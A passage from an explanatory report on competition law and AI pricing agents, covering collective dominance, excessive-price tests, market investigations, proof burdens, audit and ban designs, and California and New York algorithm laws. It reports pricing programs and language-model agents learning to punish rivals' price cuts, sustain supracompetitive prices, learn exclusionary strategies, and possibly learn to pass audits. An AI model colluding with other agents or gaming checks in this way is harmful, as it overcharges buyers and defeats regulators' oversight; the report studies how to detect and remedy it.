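The test for tacit coordination comes from merger cases. In Airtours (2002), an EU court annulled the Commission's ban on a merger between two British package-holiday companies. The Commission had feared that the three large companies left in the market would limit the number of holidays they offered. The court required it to show that the companies could monitor each other, that they had a lasting incentive to keep coordinating, and that competitors and customers could not defeat the coordination.

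Impala (2008), about a merger of two recorded-music businesses, added that firms must be able to reach a common view of how the coordination should work. The Court of Justice also warned against checking each condition mechanically. In its earlier judgment, the lower court had suggested that closely aligned prices over a long period might help prove collective dominance if they had no other reasonable explanation. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside, partly because the lower court had not examined market transparency as part of a plausible mechanism for monitoring competitors.

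The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, apply these conditions outside mergers, though the guidelines do not bind the courts. The Commission writes that it has rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination, but adds in a footnote that algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance.

The first condition is a common view of how to coordinate. Companies with similar costs, products and market shares reach one more easily because they want similar prices. The Commission now says that algorithms supplied by platforms or other third parties may help even when the companies differ. A supplier's program could calculate a pair of prices that suits both a cheap seller and an expensive one, so their managers would not have to negotiate. The experimental evidence is mixed. Keppo's team found that differences in patience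 lowered prices, but differences in model size barely did.

Sellers must also be able to notice when a competitor departs from coordinated pricing. The Commission expects AI to make this easier in markets that are otherwise hard to observe. Better monitoring can make coordination possible even between fairly impatient sellers, although it also helps competing sellers respond to each other.

A credible deterrent is the condition that best fits the punishing pair. The Commission does not require proof that anyone made a threat or carried one out, and it accepts that a return to normal competition may be a sufficient deterrent. The punishing pair's rule of charging 1.47 after a cut is such a return. An authority could prove the deterrent by forcing a price cut on frozen copies of the software and showing that the rival's response makes the cut unprofitable.

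Finally, outsiders must not be able to defeat the coordination. Suppose a third seller with the same cost and quality enters the model market and maximises its own profit while the punishing pair stays at 1.70. It would charge about 1.50 and serve half of all buyers. Each member of the pair would earn 0.153, still more than the 0.120 it would earn if all three competed. But a member that abandoned 1.70 would now gain 0.041 for one round and lose 0.033 in every later round. The discount factor needed to sustain 1.70 would rise from 0.17 to about 0.55.

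The entrant would make coordination harder but might not end it. Even if coordination continued, the entrant might defeat a case under Article 102, because the pair's combined share of sales would fall to about 47%. A combined share above 50% normally indicates dominance. Below that level, the Commission would need stronger evidence that the pair could ignore its competitor.

The guidelines leave two questions about software open. The first is whether managers must themselves understand the coordination. The Commission describes firms that know a price cut would provoke a response and share an understanding of how to coordinate. Neither manager in the punishing pair has that knowledge or understanding. A court could still reasonably treat what the program has learned as the firm's own expectation, because collective dominance depends on how firms act together economically. The Commission's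 expectation about algorithms would also make little sense if it applied only when managers understood the strategy.

It is also unclear how to treat the leader-and-learner pair. The Commission says that following a market leader can be a way to coordinate. But the learner only makes its best reply to the leader, so calling this a common policy would make it jointly dominant for competing as well as it could. A case against either seller alone would be strange too, because the learner, pricing at 1.57, makes about 62% of sales and looks more dominant than the leader.

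The stuck pair should fail the deterrence condition because neither program would respond to a price cut. The high-cost pair does respond, but only as any competing seller would, and it has no coordination to sustain.

### A high price as an abuse

Holding a dominant position is lawful, so proving that the punishing pair is collectively dominant would not make its price illegal. The Commission would also have to prove an abuse. It does not generally need to show intent to do this, because abuse is an objective concept. However, it can impose a fine only if the firm acted intentionally or negligently. A manager who had received test results showing learned punishment would find it harder to deny negligence than one who had no reason to suspect it.

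The 2026 guidelines cover only exclusionary abuses, which harm consumers by shutting out competitors. Collectively dominant sellers could commit such an abuse if their programs learned to drive out new entrants. This is plausible because language-model agents learned exclusionary strategies on their own in a 2025 study by Nikandrova and Parekh, which the CMA cites. Not every seller in the group would have to take part, as long as the abuse was one manifestation of their joint position.

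Intent sometimes matters even here. European courts generally treat prices below average variable cost, the per-unit cost of inputs that vary with output, as predatory. If the price is above that but below average total cost, the authority must prove a plan to eliminate a competitor. An autonomous program could charge such a price for months without anyone having planned to eliminate a competitor, so the form of exclusion that programs are most likely to learn might be the hardest to prove.

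High prices alone are an exploitative abuse, which harms buyers directly. The Commission says its guidance on dominance also applies to such cases, but the guidelines do not explain how to prove that a price is excessive. The test comes from United Brands (1978). An authority first asks whether the gap between the price and the seller's costs is excessive. It then asks whether the price is unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products. The Court rejected the Commission's case because the Commission had not properly analysed United Brands' costs.

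The punishing pair's price is 70% above its unit cost of 1.00, but the competitive price is already 47% above cost, so coordination has raised the price by about 15%. In its investigation of the drug company Aspen, the Commission provisionally found that prices for some cancer medicines exceeded costs by almost 300% on average. In 2021 Aspen promised to cut those prices by about 73%. No fixed percentage makes a price excessive, but a 15% increase would be a difficult test case.

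Comparing the price with competing products would not help much either, because the only competing product also costs 1.70. The authority would have to compare it with prices in similar towns or countries, or with prices from before the sellers adopted the software. It would also need reliable cost data to avoid penalising the high-cost pair.

The closest precedent is a 2008 Commission decision in a case that did not reach a court. The Commission took the preliminary view that E.ON and other large German electricity producers were collectively dominant, and that E.ON might have withheld electricity to raise wholesale prices. E.ON denied this but agreed to sell about 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity. An authority can identify withholding output as an act separate from pricing, but the punishing pair only posts prices, so an authority would probably have to show that the prices themselves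 were unfair.

### Powers that need no infringement

British law allows the CMA to act on high prices without calling them illegal. In a market investigation, the CMA asks whether any feature of a market, including its structure or the conduct of its sellers, has an adverse effect on competition. It can therefore sometimes remedy coordination without proving a common understanding.

The Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, used this power against large cement producers in Great Britain. In January 2014 it found that they were coordinating, but did not find that they had made an agreement. It required one of them to sell a cement plant, delayed the publication of industry data, and stopped producers from sending all their customers the same letter announcing a price rise. Such letters had helped producers show competitors where prices were going.

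A similar order could require the punishing pair to use software that does not punish price cuts. An investigation could also deal with the stuck pair, whose programs harm buyers even though they do not coordinate. The CMA could order both sellers to test lower prices regularly. It would first have to prove that competition was not working, and it could not fine the sellers for past conduct. An investigation normally takes up to 18 months and can be extended by six, so the sellers may have replaced their software by the time it ends.

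Germany introduced a comparable power in 2023, in Section 32f of its Competition Act. After studying a sector, the Federal Cartel Office can order changes if it finds a significant and continuing disruption of competition that its other powers seem insufficient to address. The law lists uniform or coordinated conduct as one possible form of disruption. The office can stop firms from disclosing information that encourages parallel conduct and, as a last resort, can break up dominant companies.

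The disruption must normally have persisted or recurred over three years, with no sign that it will probably end within the next two. The study of German petrol stations covered only about six months of higher margins for a typical pair, which would be too short. The office opened its first case under this power in March 2025, about published price assessments in the wholesale fuel trade. That case concerns how information circulates between companies, which is easier to change than what a program has learned from public prices.

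### Matching evidence to the legal conditions

| Legal condition | Evidence that could establish it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between sellers | Messages, records of who opened a supplier's notice, or a test of whether one client's confidential data affects another's price | Public prices alone do not show contact |
| No other plausible explanation for parallel prices | Reruns of both programs without contact | Independent learning may produce the same price |
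| A common view of how to coordinate | Frozen policies that return to the same high price, supported by a conduct test | The stuck pair can give the same results |
| Ability to monitor | Logs of when each program reads and answers its rival's price | Competing sellers monitor prices too |
| A credible deterrent | Forced price cuts that the rival's response makes unprofitable | The result can depend on the size of the cut |
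| No effective outside pressure | Estimates of how buyers would switch, and evidence of past entry | New sellers may behave differently from past ones |
| An excessive and unfair price | Cost records and prices in comparable markets | The comparison markets may also be coordinated |
| An adverse effect on competition in the UK, or a continuing disruption in Germany | Adoption studies, conduct tests, calibrated regret and frozen-policy tests | Costs and demand may have changed too |

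Evidence that helps an authority prove collective dominance under Article 102 can weaken its case under Article 101. If a frozen-policy test shows that each program punishes price cuts, the authority has evidence of the deterrent that collective dominance requires. But the same finding offers a reason for each seller to keep its price high without any contact, and such an alternative explanation can defeat an Article 101 case built on parallel prices.

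## Who should have to prove what

A frozen-policy test can show that two programs punish each other's price cuts, but a court still needs a rule for how to treat that result. A law that does not require proof of intent has to specify what the authority must prove, how the seller may respond, and how certain the court must be.

### Burdens, presumptions and standards of proof

Lawyers distinguish two burdens. A party with the burden of production must put forward enough evidence on a point for the court to consider it. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince the court, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

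A presumption is a rule that makes a court accept a second fact once a party has proved a first. If the presumption is rebuttable, the other party may disprove the second fact. Suppose a law presumed coordination from certain test results, and a seller produced invoices for a unit cost of 1.26. If the presumption moved only the burden of production to the seller, the authority would then have to convince the court that the invoices were wrong or irrelevant. If it also moved the burden of persuasion, the seller would have to convince the court that they were right. In American federal civil cases, presumptions normally move only the burden of production.

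The standard of proof is the degree of certainty a court needs. In most civil cases, a fact has to be more likely than not, which British lawyers call the balance of probabilities. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts avoid expressing this as a percentage, but commentators often suggest 90% or 95%.

### Combining several tests

In the earlier example of 1,000 markets, the screen flagged 16 coordinated markets and 98 competitive ones. Suppose the authority then applies a conduct test that catches 80% of coordinated markets and wrongly flags 5% of competitive ones. About 12.8 coordinated markets and 4.9 competitive ones would remain, so the probability that a flagged market is coordinated would rise from 14% to 72%. A regret audit with the same error rates would then raise it to 98%.

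These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent, meaning that a competitive market that one test wrongly flags is no more likely than any other competitive market to be wrongly flagged by the next. The high-cost pair shows how this assumption can fail. If an authority mistakenly believed that the pair's unit cost was 1.00, a screen for more profitable prices would flag the pair, a conduct test would favour coordination, and an audit would find regret. All three results would come from the same mistake about the cost, so they would not be three separate pieces of evidence.

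Each of the two later tests wrongly flags 5% of the 980 competitive markets, or 49 markets. About five of those 49 will be among the 98 that the screen flagged if the errors are independent, but all 49 could be among them if hidden costs cause the errors.

| Tests passed through | Coordinated markets left | Competitive markets left, independent errors | Probability of coordination | Competitive markets left, shared errors | Probability of coordination |
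|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 16 | 98 | 14% | 98 | 14% |
| Screen and conduct test | 12.8 | 4.9 | 72% | 49 | 21% |
| All three | 10.2 | 0.2 | 98% | 49 | 17% |

When the errors are shared, adding the audit makes the evidence worse, because it misses a fifth of the coordinated markets and clears none of the competitive ones.

The results also depend on how common coordination is, which nobody knows. If only 5 of the 1,000 markets were coordinated, the probability of coordination would be 39% after the conduct test and 91% after the audit, even if the errors were independent.

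If a court accepted all these assumptions, a 72% probability of coordination would meet the civil standard, although about five of the 18 remaining markets would be competitive. A 98% probability of coordination would not by itself support a criminal conviction under the Sherman Act, because the prosecutor also has to prove an agreement and intent, which none of these tests measures.

An authority should choose tests that fail for different reasons. For example, a conduct test usually requires cost data, but forcing one agent to cut its price can reveal an excessive reaction from the others without that data.

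Even these two tests can share an error, because both depend on how many people buy nothing. Suppose the authority estimates each seller's share of potential buyers at 30% when it is 43.5%. The competitive reaction to a small price change would then seem to be 0.13 per unit instead of 0.33, so the high-cost seller's ordinary reaction would look excessive. The conduct test would give a weight of about 0.45 on the rival's profit, even if the authority knew the true cost and how sensitive buyers were to price.

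### Five possible designs

The table compares five designs for a law that does not depend on intent. A design gives the wrong result in a case if it penalises sellers that are not coordinating or leaves a supracompetitive price in place.

| Design | What the authority proves | How the seller can answer | Cases it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on software that punishes price cuts | The software has the banned property | The test used the wrong version or unrealistic inputs | Misses the stuck pair, the leader and the shared-model pair |
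| Duty to pass a data audit | The seller failed the audit or did not take it | Its true costs, or better data | Penalises the stuck pair, and the high-cost pair if it cannot prove its costs; misses the shared-model pair |
| Presumption of coordination when two tests agree | Prices fit joint-profit maximisation, and the software makes price cuts unprofitable by overreacting | Its true costs, or a competitive reason for the reaction | Misses the stuck pair, the leader and the shared-model pair |
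| Safe harbour for audited software | The seller has no valid certificate, and then the rest of an ordinary case | A valid certificate | Can protect the stuck pair, the leader, and a pair that learns to punish after the audit |
| Market remedies without fault | Competition is not working, and the remedy is proportionate | Its true costs, or a less burdensome remedy | Can burden the high-cost pair if the authority gets its costs wrong |

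### Banning certain pricing rules

Harrington proposes an outright ban on pricing algorithms with properties that support supracompetitive prices. An authority would show that an algorithm has such a property by reading its code or by entering data and recording the resulting prices. It would not have to prove an agreement, and the seller could not defend the algorithm by pointing to its benefits. Harrington also considers a milder version under Section 5 of the FTC Act, in which the Federal Trade Commission would weigh those benefits against the algorithm's tendency to collude.

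The main difficulty is choosing which property of a pricing program to ban. In Harrington's simplest example, two sellers can each charge only a high or a low price, and the ban covers any program that bases its price on its rival's past prices. Harrington does not recommend this rule for real markets. It would prohibit the learner's program, and also the high-cost pair's if they tracked each other's prices, although these sellers are only competing. It would allow the programs used by the stuck pair and the leader.

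Such a ban might also be easy to evade. Harrington compares it to attempts to stop a lending program from discriminating by race. Removing race from the data may not be enough, because the program can infer it from a person's address, income and education. Similarly, a pricing program that has no access to its rival's price might infer a price cut from a drop in its own sales. In the model market, its share of buyers would fall from 43% to 34% if the rival cut its price from 1.70 to 1.57.

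The narrower ban in the table would cover software that reacts to a price cut more strongly than a competing seller would, making the cut unprofitable. It would prohibit the punishing pair but allow the high-cost pair and the learner.

To find suitable properties, Harrington suggests running learning programs in many simulated markets and looking for properties that appear when prices are collusive but not when they are competitive. Researchers would then ban those properties and rerun the simulations to check that high prices became rarer and competitive prices did not change. Later work suggests this will be hard, since even Eschenbaum and Meylahn's bottleneck measure was almost uninformative when programs faced new rivals.

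### Chilling effects

A ban could discourage sellers from using software that benefits buyers. Harrington lists four legitimate uses of automated pricing: estimating demand, finding the most profitable price, adjusting quickly to market conditions, and tailoring prices to individual customers. None requires a seller to influence its rivals' future prices. Some may hinder coordination, because random price trials disturb a stable price and rivals cannot easily monitor personalised prices.

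This is a good argument for the narrow ban but not for a broad one. Rules that undercut the cheapest rival depend entirely on the rival's price, and in Musolff's Amazon data they initially lowered prices. Harrington accepts that if the properties that help sellers collude are also the useful ones, a ban will either have little effect or discourage competition.

Cautious sellers might give up useful software if they could not tell whether it was legal. Harrington therefore wants a well-defined test that managers can run themselves, and software that periodically checks its own pricing rule. The authority would still need to vary the test so that programs could not simply learn to pass it.

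### A duty to pass an audit

A seller required to pass a regret audit would have to produce the data and show that its regret was low. This makes sense for costs, which the seller knows better than anyone else.

With the full audit, however, the error margin is so large that the outcome of almost every case would depend on who bears the burden of persuasion. If sellers had to prove that their regret was low, all of them would fail, including those that competed, whereas no seller would fail if the authority had to prove that their regret was high.

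A more practical duty would require a seller to test one or two lower prices and either adopt a more profitable one or explain why not. The test would reveal the stuck pair's mistake. The trial in the earlier example needed about 10,600 visitors in all, which would take seven months for a shop with 50 visitors a day. The duty should therefore apply only to larger sellers or to software companies that can run trials across many clients.

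A seller could reasonably explain that it rejected a lower price to attract repeat customers or save stock. But it should not be able to defend the choice by saying that the lower price would start a price war, because that threat keeps the punishing pair's price high.

### A presumption when two tests agree

A law could presume coordination when a conduct test favours joint-profit maximisation and a forced price cut shows that the software punishes cuts. Requiring both findings would exclude the stuck and high-cost pairs, because neither punishes a cut.

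The seller could then produce evidence that the authority lacked. Suppose that after the screen and the conduct test, four in five of the remaining competing sellers could clear themselves with cost records, and none of the coordinating sellers could. The probability that a seller who had not been cleared was coordinating would rise from 72% to 93%. Some coordinating sellers might try to inflate their costs. A shop that owned its wholesaler, for example, could have the wholesaler charge it 1.26 for a product that cost the wholesaler 1.00. The authority would therefore need access to the records of related companies.

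The presumption should shift only the burden of production. Sellers can be expected to supply invoices, but a small shop may have no way to prove that a neural network never punishes price cuts. In an American criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove every element of the crime, so a presumption could not replace proof of an agreement.

The two tests can still be wrong about what keeps the price high. Some Q-learning programs punish price rises as well as cuts, and others could have earned more with a complicated series of prices that they never tried. The seller should be able to rebut the presumption by rerunning the market with its program limited to a competitive response to price cuts. If the price stayed at 1.70, the punishment was probably not sustaining it.

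It would also be fair to limit fines to prices charged after the seller had received the test results. The managers of the punishing pair may have had no way of knowing what their software had learned before then, but they could replace it once they had the results.

### A safe harbour for audited software

A safe harbour would protect sellers that used certified software, even if high prices later emerged. It would help small shops most, since they could buy certified software without testing it themselves.

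The certificate would have to specify the software's version, settings and prompt, because changing any of these can change the price. A program that keeps learning could become uncertified without anyone updating it. The result also depends on which programs the rivals use. Ten common pricing programs can be combined in 55 ways in a market of two sellers and 715 ways in a market of four. Testing each program separately would miss combinations that raise prices, such as the mix of Gemini and Claude agents described earlier.

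A safe harbour could also create new shared-model pairs by encouraging sellers to buy the same few certified programs. Because of these problems, a certificate should protect sellers only from fines for past prices. If the authority later finds that certified software keeps prices high, it should still be able to order sellers to change it.

### Remedies without fault

Of the five designs, only market investigations, such as those in Britain, suit the stuck pair, because they do not require a finding of coordination. For the same reason, the authority could order sellers that share a model to correct an error that raises their prices.

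An authority can reduce the harm from its mistakes by choosing a remedy that costs competing sellers little. If it mistook the high-cost pair for a punishing pair, a price cap of 1.47 would halve that pair's margin. An order not to punish price cuts would cost the pair almost nothing, because its software already doesn't punish them.

The drawback is weak deterrence. Sellers keep what they earned before the order, so they have less reason to check their software in advance.

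### Penalties in a simulated market

In September 2026, Garra tested whether penalties could lower prices set by DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the two-seller model market. In one treatment, the agents' prompts warned them that somebody was monitoring the market. In another, the simulation deducted a penalty from each seller's profit in every round, according to the formula

profit the agent sees = actual profit − φ × X

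where φ is the probability of detection, which rises with the average market price, and X is the seller's accumulated overcharge above the competitive price. Garra based the penalty on an economic model in which a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

The table shows results for agents that Garra told not to undermine profitability. Garra calculates the index from prices, so the table also includes the usual profit-based index, calculated assuming both sellers charged the average price.

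| Treatment | Average price | Index from prices | Index from profits | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 3 of 7 |

With the other prompt, which encouraged experiments and mentioned undercutting, average prices were below the competitive level in all three treatments.

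The agents did not know the penalty formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator. A penalty can therefore lower prices even if neither the agent nor its owner intends to comply with a law, as long as the penalty is counted in the profit the agent tries to increase.

This is still far from a real fine. The simulated regulator knew the competitive price, needed no proof and acted in every round, whereas a real fine may come years later. If the regulator assumed a unit cost of 1.00, it would penalise the high-cost pair as much as the punishing pair. Garra also used only one model and seven runs per treatment.

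Another treatment added a third seller that chose random prices around 1.47. The agents' average price fell to about 1.33, below the 1.38 that Garra calculates as competitive in such a market. This was the largest effect, but an authority cannot easily add a competitor to a market, and part of the fall came from the ordinary competition that a third seller brings.

In practice, a penalty has to be larger than the extra profit because authorities do not catch every case. The three tests in the earlier example would together catch 51% of coordinated markets. Even if every detected case led to a penalty, the penalty would have to be about twice the seller's extra profit to remove the gain from coordination. A stricter standard of proof would protect more competing sellers from wrongful penalties, but penalties would have to be larger to deter coordination equally well.

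### Keeping the evidence

None of these designs works if the evidence has disappeared by the time an investigation begins. A learning program overwrites its own pricing rule, and an AI company may withdraw the model behind a pricing agent. American federal courts can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if a party destroyed them to keep them from the other side. Routine overwriting would not meet that condition, so a law would have to require companies to preserve the evidence in advance.

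A useful record would contain every price, the time it was posted, the rivals' prices the software had seen, the sales that followed and the cost the seller had entered. Programs that choose prices at random should also record the probability of each choice, because an auditor needs those probabilities to calculate regret. A shop with 10,000 products and hourly repricing would make about 88 million entries a year. At 100 bytes each, they would take about 9 gigabytes, which is cheap to store.

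Sellers would also have to keep each version of the software and its settings, so an examiner could recreate the program that set a disputed price. For a language model, they would have to keep the full prompt, including the price history and the agent's own notes. A summary of the instructions would not be enough, because changing only the last sentences of a prompt shifted average prices in several experiments.

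A shop that uses a model through a remote service cannot preserve the model, so the duty to preserve it would have to extend to the company that runs the service. That company could keep old versions available to authorities for a few years. Otherwise, an examiner would test a newer model that might set quite different prices.

The authority also needs a right to access frozen policies, which sellers could provide without handing over the code. If a seller failed to keep a version, the law could let the court presume that the missing version would have failed the test. The presumption should apply to whichever company had the duty to keep the version, so that a shop isn't penalized because its supplier lost the file.

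### Who answers for an agent

The company that uses an agent, the vendor that sells the pricing software and the developer of the underlying model can all affect the price. American companies are responsible for antitrust violations by their employees, even when the employees disobeyed orders. Harrington argues that this rule is hard to extend to software, because liability requires a mutual understanding and courts are unlikely to accept that programs understand anything.

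Harrington illustrates the point with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions correctly by following a book of instructions, without understanding the answers. Some lawyers object that programmers create the software and could have made it obey the law. Harrington replies that the current law only requires programs not to communicate with each other as managers might, so two programs that coordinate through prices alone would already comply.

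Asil and Wollmann argued in a 2023 article, cited in Chen's *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (2026), that large language models can have the criminal intent to collude. Chen thinks comparing software to people is a mistake. Chen would instead regulate features of pricing systems that affect competition, including how firmly they commit sellers to a strategy, what data they use, and whether a third party supplies them to competitors.

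A law based on what the software does avoids the question of whether the software understands what it is doing. The firm using the software should be responsible for the price, because it chose the software, keeps the profit and can turn the software off. That responsibility would also give the firm a reason to demand test results from its vendor.

The case against vendors and developers depends on how much they control. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Brave New World of Robot Cartels* (2017) argues that punishing companies just for designing pricing software would go too far, and compares this to sentencing a gun manufacturer for a murder someone else committed. The comparison fits a developer whose general-purpose model a shop uses for pricing, but it is less convincing for a vendor that runs the software every day, sees competing clients' prices and chooses what the program tries to maximise.

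Such a vendor should itself have to test how its clients' programs react to each other, since no single client can do so. A model developer could be required only to keep old versions of its model and help an authority test them, unless the developer knew that the model kept prices high and sold it for pricing anyway. Chen notes that other scholars have proposed extending liability to the designers of collusive algorithms. A rule that didn't limit developers' duties in this way could make them refuse all pricing customers.

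### California's law on shared algorithms

The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) has already changed some of these rules by amending the state's main antitrust law from 1 January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology that two or more persons use and that uses competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term. The data need not be confidential, and "price" includes wages.

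The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if the user or distributor coerces someone into adopting a recommended price. Distribution includes selling software by subscription, so vendors can be liable. In November 2025, the Division of Petroleum Market Oversight alerted companies in California's petrol market to the new rules in *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025).

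Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) points out that the law may add little in practice, because a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion. The coercion rule could matter in a case like the one against Atlantic City's hotels, where the vendor allegedly told hotels to override its prices only in extreme circumstances. But the law does not define coercion, so courts will have to decide whether that kind of pressure is enough.

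The change with the widest reach applies to complaints in every case under California's antitrust law, whether or not software is involved. To plead a conspiracy, a plaintiff now has to allege only facts that make it plausible, not facts that tend to exclude independent action. This makes it easier to reach discovery, where the sellers may have to hand over logs and frozen policies. The plaintiff must still prove the conspiracy at trial. Federal courts normally apply their own pleading rules even to claims under state law, so the change may matter mainly in state court.

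The algorithm provisions do not cover the punishing pair, because each seller uses its own software. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes the legislature's analysis that businesses using "their own proprietary pricing tools remain unaffected". The new pleading rule does apply to a claim against such sellers, but high prices and fast software might still not be enough to make a conspiracy plausible.

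Two shops that give the same language model their competitors' public prices come closer to the definition, because they are arguably using a common pricing algorithm. They still would not violate the law without a conspiracy or coercion.

### New York's rent law and the federal ruling

New York's law goes further but covers only residential rents. As reproduced in FindLaw's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units*, it treats a landlord as having made an unlawful agreement if the landlord, knowingly or with reckless disregard, sets rents on the recommendation of software "performing a coordinating function". CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge* describes the law as the first statewide ban of its kind and reports that it bars landlords from pooling rental data of any type for pricing.

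In the Atlantic City case, the plaintiffs needed to show an understanding among the hotels themselves. Under New York's law, the state would only need to prove that a landlord knowingly or recklessly based rents on recommendations from such software. The state would still have to prove the landlord's state of mind, but not an actual agreement.

RealPage challenged the law in federal court. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized Pricing Laws* (Devlin, 2026) reports that Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision on software recommendations on 29 September 2026. She held that the recommendations are commercial speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects, even though software generates them. A law that restricts commercial speech must pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires a reasonable fit between the law and its goals.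 She found that RealPage would likely show that the provision fails this test.

The decision is preliminary, and the court called it a "close call". Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge considered RealPage only "marginally" likely to win. Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction* reports that New York's attorney general has asked the court to reconsider. RealPage has urged the court to stand by its ruling.

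The New York law would not cover two landlords each running a separate program on their own records, because they would not be pooling data. A landlord's private program that collected competitors' advertised rents would be a harder case, because the ban is not limited to confidential data. Neither state's law clearly prohibits separate programs from learning to punish each other's price cuts.

A law aimed at that behaviour might be easier to defend under the First Amendment. RealPage's software recommends prices to landlords, whereas a fully autonomous agent sets the price itself. The ruling leaves open whether such an agent's pricing rule counts as speech. If it does, a ban limited to software that demonstrably punishes price cuts would fit the goal of lower prices more closely than a ban on every recommendation based on pooled data.
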